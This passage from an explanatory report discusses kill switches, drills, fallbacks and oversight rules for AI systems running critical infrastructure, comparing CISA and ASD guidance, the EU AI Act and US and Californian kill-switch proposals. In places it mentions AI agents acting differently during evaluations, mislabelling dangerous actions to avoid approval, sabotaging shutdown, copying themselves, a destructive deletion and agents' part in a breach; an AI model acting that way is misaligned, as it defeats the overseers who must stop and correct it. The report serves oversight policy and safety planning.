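Attackers are also getting faster. According to Dragos, the 2015 attack took about 20 people 45 minutes by hand, but by 2016 the attackers had built software that could do the same in 45 seconds. A person would probably press the kill switch too late, as in the PocketOS deletion. The NCSC's chief technology officer similarly warned in August 2026 that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough. Against fast attacks, a utility has to rely mainly on limits already in place when the first command arrives.

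### Testing the switch without causing an outage

A switch that fails 22% of the time could still pass twelve monthly drills in a row. The utility can test the technical part more often. A program could block the AI system's path to one zone for a minute every night and confirm that the executor rejects its commands. After 365 successes, the upper limit on the failure rate would be below 1%, if the nights are independent and the test resembles a real stop.

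People need a longer exercise. The utility could begin by discussing who would do what, then practise cutting off the AI system in a simulator. It could repeat the drill on the live network during a quiet afternoon, with extra staff present, before trying it on a night shift or during the evening peak. The NCSC suggests that organisations begin autonomous work during office hours, when more people can oversee it, which is sensible for drills too. Staff should record how long each step took, including the time spent looking for someone authorised to press the switch.

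A drill should last long enough to test the fallback. A five-minute interruption can show that the network block works, but it may not reveal that a level switch will let a tank overflow two hours later. The utility should also check that everything is back to normal afterward. Knight Capital ran a disaster-recovery test one weekend in October 2011, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. According to the SEC, Knight lost nearly \$7.5 million. Knight then limited when that system could operate and added the test data to a checklist, but it did not broadly review how it prevented mistaken orders in the ten months before its larger loss.

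After each drill, staff should remove the test settings, compare the live readings with those from before the drill, and have a second person check the result. Skipping drills because of the risk would leave faults undiscovered until a real emergency.

### One deployment or every copy of a model?

An operator's kill switch removes an AI system from one organisation's equipment. Other proposals, including some kill-switch bills, would let a developer or a government withdraw a model from all its users, perhaps because it has a dangerous flaw that hundreds of operators could not each deal with in time.

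A model-wide shutdown could stop a fault that is spreading between organisations. It could also deprive power, water and transport companies of a service they rely on, all at once. The Virginia disconnections show why the timing matters, although data centres left the grid there for a different reason. A single water utility could fall back on its level switches and ask a neighbouring company for staff. If fifty utilities lost the same model on the same evening, many would need staff from the same neighbours.

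The developer could reduce this risk by withdrawing some functions later than others. It might immediately block the model from sending commands but leave forecasts available for a few hours, if they were still trustworthy. An urgent flaw might not allow time for that, so each utility has to prepare for the model to become unavailable without notice, whether because of a shutdown, a broken internet connection or the failure of its supplier.

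Running the model on the utility's own computers gives some protection. The NCSC places a locally hosted model with no external network access at the strictest level of its network controls. A local copy would keep working if the developer's service went offline, but a remote shutdown might not reach it. Someone at the utility would then have to learn of the flaw and press the local switch, even at night or on a weekend.

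## What do laws and official guidance require?

There is plenty of official advice on limiting an AI system's authority, but much less law. The most detailed guidance for power and water companies is voluntary. The European Union's binding rules on human oversight do not apply to AI in critical infrastructure until December 2027. The best-known kill-switch proposals in the United States are still bills, and they would apply to the companies that supply AI models, not the utilities that use them.

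Older laws apply whether a person or an AI system operates the controls. A water utility, for example, must meet legal limits on what its water contains even if an AI system sets the chlorine dose. These laws specify the result and largely leave the utility to decide who or what may adjust its equipment.

### Advice on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advised operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure without a human in the loop. They did not advise prohibiting it, so the imaginary utility could follow this advice and still let its AI system start single pumps within a daily budget.

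If an AI system only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest passing them through the operator's existing change process. They urge more caution when a system directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. If an AI system updates control logic, they want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. The utility's own tiers are stricter because they bar the AI system from PLC programs altogether.

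The agencies are firmest about language models. They write that these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), and warn that AI can fabricate plausible but false information. By "safety" they mean physical safety, and their examples include systems that deliver chemicals, so choosing a chlorine dose is probably a safety decision. The advice is less clear on whether an operator may choose the dose after reading a language model's summary.

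The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems, and to update their safety and incident procedures with steps for bypassing or replacing the AI.

The agencies advise testing an AI system first on equipment built for the purpose, then on realistic systems outside production, including real control hardware, and only then in the live plant. Their guidance covers these early steps towards controlling a plant, but not how to extend a change from one site to the next.

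Some of the agencies' most practical advice concerns contracts with equipment suppliers, which now sell devices with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies suggest that a contract should specify when AI features can be switched off, give the operator control over this, and require the supplier to report signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A utility that buys a pump controller with AI it cannot disable has an incomplete kill switch from the start. A contract can also turn voluntary advice into a duty that the utility can enforce against its supplier.

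The agencies state that following their guidance is voluntary. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for infrastructure. An operator who wants to buy a certified AI controller may therefore have few options.

### Advice on AI agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, deals mainly with agents built on language models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), wrote it with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

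The agencies advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Otherwise an agent could avoid approval by labelling a dangerous action as routine. They recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, much as the utility's tiers do, and requiring a human check for actions such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should be quarantined until a person reviews it.

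Several agents should have to approve a moderate-stakes action, and a person should also have to approve a high-stakes one. If the utility treated closing a valve between zones as moderate-stakes, it could follow this advice without asking an operator to approve the closure.

That would be weaker than the utility's own rule, which requires an operator to approve the closure. The agencies do not ask that the approving agents run on different models or use different evidence. Language models often make the same mistakes, so three copies of one model might all approve a closure that cuts off zone 7.

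The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, yet they also describe how to approve high-stakes actions. This is probably because a low-risk task can lead to a risky step. For example, an agent tidying up old files may come across the only backup of a database, and the agencies want controls that stop it from proceeding without approval.

They recommend phased autonomy for new deployments, in which an agent starts with restricted access, gains more as evaluations support it, and loses some after failures. They don't specify how many error-free actions each step requires, so a utility has to calculate its own number, as in the earlier example of 1,200 valve closures.

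They also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Good results from a test that the agent could recognise are weak grounds for promoting it. Shadow mode may help because the agent receives the same live data as in normal work, but engineers would have to make sure that nothing in its instructions reveals the trial.

Several other recommendations match limits that the utility already uses:

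- People should be able to interrupt an agent while it works.
- Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs.
- When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person.
- Engineers should keep earlier versions so that they can return to one that behaved well.

All of this is advice, and the agencies add that their guide is general material, not legal advice.

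### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is a binding regulation. For permitted uses, it places the heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

An AI system is therefore not high-risk just because a water company uses it. The Act's introductory notes give water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, and they exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. A model that forecasts demand so that the utility can buy cheaper electricity would probably not count as a safety component.

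The utility's pump scheduler is harder to classify. Its purpose is to save money, but a failure could empty a tank. The Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, which suggests that the scheduler is one. The introductory notes suggest that it isn't, because they describe safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not. These can help an operator classify such a system, but they can't override the Act.

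Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard or override the system's output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A button that shut down the utility's pumps along with its AI system might comply with a careless reading of the article but leave the town without water.

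Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, it may be enough for an operator to supervise the AI system and be able to override it, if there is time to notice a mistake. The article does not require a person to approve every action. The Act requires two people to verify some results, but only when an AI system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, not when it helps run infrastructure.

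The duty about automation bias may achieve little if a supplier only adds a warning to the manual, because reminders to verify made no difference in Skitka's experiment.

Operators must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

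These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. Control equipment often lasts for decades, so some AI controllers could run for years without having to meet Article 14.

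### Levels of autonomy in aviation, nuclear power and the grid

Some regulators grade AI by how much it does without a person. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning uses three levels. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 the person and the AI work as a team, and at level 3 the AI acts much more independently. The detailed guidance covers only levels 1 and 2.

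The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI has a similar scale, running from no AI at level 0 to fully autonomous decisions at level 4. At level 3 the machine decides and a person supervises. The commission presents the levels as notional and uses them to prepare for the applications it may have to review. The scale does not give a power station permission to use AI at any level.

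Both scales grade an application as a whole, so they are as coarse as ExxonMobil's levels. A regulator could use such a scale to decide how closely to examine a system, but the operator would still need a list of permitted actions.

NERC's binding standards for the North American grid require the organisations that run the high-voltage network to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators. This requirement does not specify which actions an AI system may take before an operator responds.

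### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others if the computing power used to develop the system was worth more than \$100 million and the company and its affiliates earned at least \$500 million from it in the previous year. It would not cover a utility that only uses such a system to schedule its pumps.

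A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent operations to a backup, but the final rules could still omit both.

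The department could order a company to act after determining that a serious incident had occurred. One trigger is unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or \$100 million of damage. Other triggers require no physical harm, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or defying its operator's instructions in critical infrastructure. The bill's emergency power is narrower than the one described by a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The supporter describes a power to act when a system poses a credible risk of catastrophe, but the bill requires an incident to have already happened.

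According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would get no direct access to the company's servers.

A utility that relied on the model could lose it with little warning. The company would have to notify users as far as practicable, but the bill sets no minimum notice. Only the company, not the affected utilities, could ask for reconsideration. It would have 48 hours to do so, and the department would then have five days to answer. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a mistaken one could last seven days before the department had to respond, and a court challenge could take longer. A utility's fallback should therefore be able to run for well over a week.

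The bill also requires little proof before an emergency that a company's switch works. The department would have to verify compliance after an order, through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The bill does not require a drill beforehand, although the department's rules could add one. It also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company that first learned in an emergency that its switch did not work might avoid a fine by repairing it a few weeks later. Otherwise, penalties could reach \$2 million a day, or \$20 million a day for violating an emergency order.

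On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act has also stalled. In September 2026, the Senate blocked his request to advance it by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection can defeat such a request, so the outcome does not show how a majority would vote.

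### California's proposal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented a plan in late 2026 that goes further than the federal bill on testing. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the plan is based on a state report about AI safety in 2026 and beyond. The report recommends giving the state power to issue binding orders to disable an advanced model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat. An order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court.

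Developers would work with their cloud providers to prepare shutdown procedures that cover stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test the procedures regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Developers would have to report a dangerous incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, or within 24 hours if a catastrophe were imminent.

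The developer would remain responsible for containing a fault, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers, which would include a utility's local copy, are hard to disable.

These are recommendations, and the state legislature would have to turn them into law. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could block California's independent tests and shorter deadlines. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from adding substantive duties of their own for AI developers on disclosing risks, undergoing outside audits or reporting incidents. It is less clear whether the bill would affect shutdown orders, which are not among those three areas. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed in November to keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules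 do, but she had not yet published the revised text.

### Should a switch be mandatory?

Supporters of the federal bill want the authority and the procedure settled before an emergency. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by Lieu's office, praises the sponsors for acting before a crisis forces them to. A company without such a procedure can lose money, as Knight Capital did.

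A developer that leaves a faulty model running keeps the revenue, while its customers and the public bear much of the damage, so the developer may wait longer than it should to shut the model down. A legal duty to do so, with a large enough fine, would make delay more expensive.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) presents the case against the act. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to deal with cyber intrusions. He is right about fast failures, because officials would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult two other parts of the government, while the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. An order could still help with a flaw that kept causing damage for several days or affected hundreds of operators in turn.

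Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop there. This is more likely if the law only requires companies to have a switch, since they can comply by installing one that nobody ever tests. It would be much harder to comply with a requirement to show an inspector that the model stops within five minutes.

Reason compares the bill to the years of approvals that it says held back commercial drones in the US. The comparison is loose, because the bill would not make companies seek approval before releasing a model. Its burden would come from building the controls and from the risk of a mistaken order.

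The magazine also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. But the sponsor's copy of the bill is stamped 13 July, about eight days before OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the breach. A stronger criticism is that the bill might not have applied to the breach that brought it public attention. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to others.

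In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The federal bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It is vaguer about what could be shut off and when, since an order could range from suspending one account to shutting down a model that thousands of organisations use.

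For those organisations, the main worry is continuity of service, which TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also raises. In the earlier example, stopping the AI system cost a utility \$2,000 with a good fallback and \$100,000 with a poor one. If an order stopped the same model at fifty utilities, the total would be \$100,000 with good fallbacks and \$5 million with poor ones. A government that wants the power to withdraw a model should therefore also make sure essential services can run without it.

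Requiring each infrastructure operator to have a local switch for stopping its AI system and a tested fallback avoids several of these objections. The operator knows the plant, can act within minutes and affects only its own network if it stops the system by mistake. Such a rule would still cost money, and regular drills would be a heavier burden for a small utility with one person on each shift than for a national grid company. It would also do nothing about a model that causes harm outside infrastructure, which is a large part of what the federal bill is for.

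### Which limits each text covers

| Limit | EU AI Act (binding from December 2027) | CISA and partners on OT (voluntary) | ASD's ACSC and partners on agents (voluntary) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | California report (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-only mode | Not required | Limit active control without a person in the loop | Low-risk tasks and minimum permissions only | Not covered | Not reported |
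| Approval gate | People must be able to override the system | A person in the loop, especially for critical actions | Human approval for high-impact actions | Not covered | Not reported |
| Dual approval | Only for remote identification of people | Not covered | Several agents for moderate stakes, and a person as well for high stakes | Not covered | Not reported |
| Staged rollout | Testing before sale | Tests outside production first | Phased access and autonomy | Not covered | Not reported |
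| Kill switch | A stop button or similar procedure | Operator control over disabling AI features | Interruption during a task | The supplier must be able to stop its model | The state could order a shutdown |
| Fallback | Backup plans are one way to make a system robust | Conventional automation or manual operation | Partial service after a failure, and return to an earlier version | The rules must consider backups | Not reported |
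| Proof that the limit works | Testing and a compliance assessment, usually by the supplier | Tests of the AI system and regular audits | Regular tests of whether agents can bypass safeguards | Verification after an order | Regular independent tests of shutdown procedures |

California's proposal comes closest to requiring independent proof, but it covers developers' shutdown procedures, not the approval steps in a control room. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to test their safeguards, including human review. The EU Act will require effective oversight, but suppliers of systems for critical infrastructure will normally assess their own compliance.

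The EU Act, the two sets of guidance and the federal bill set no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch and no maximum time for stopping an AI system, so an operator could write these figures into its purchase contract. Before making the final payment, the water utility might require the supplier to show that the AI system loses its access within one minute and that the pumps then run for a full day on their level switches.
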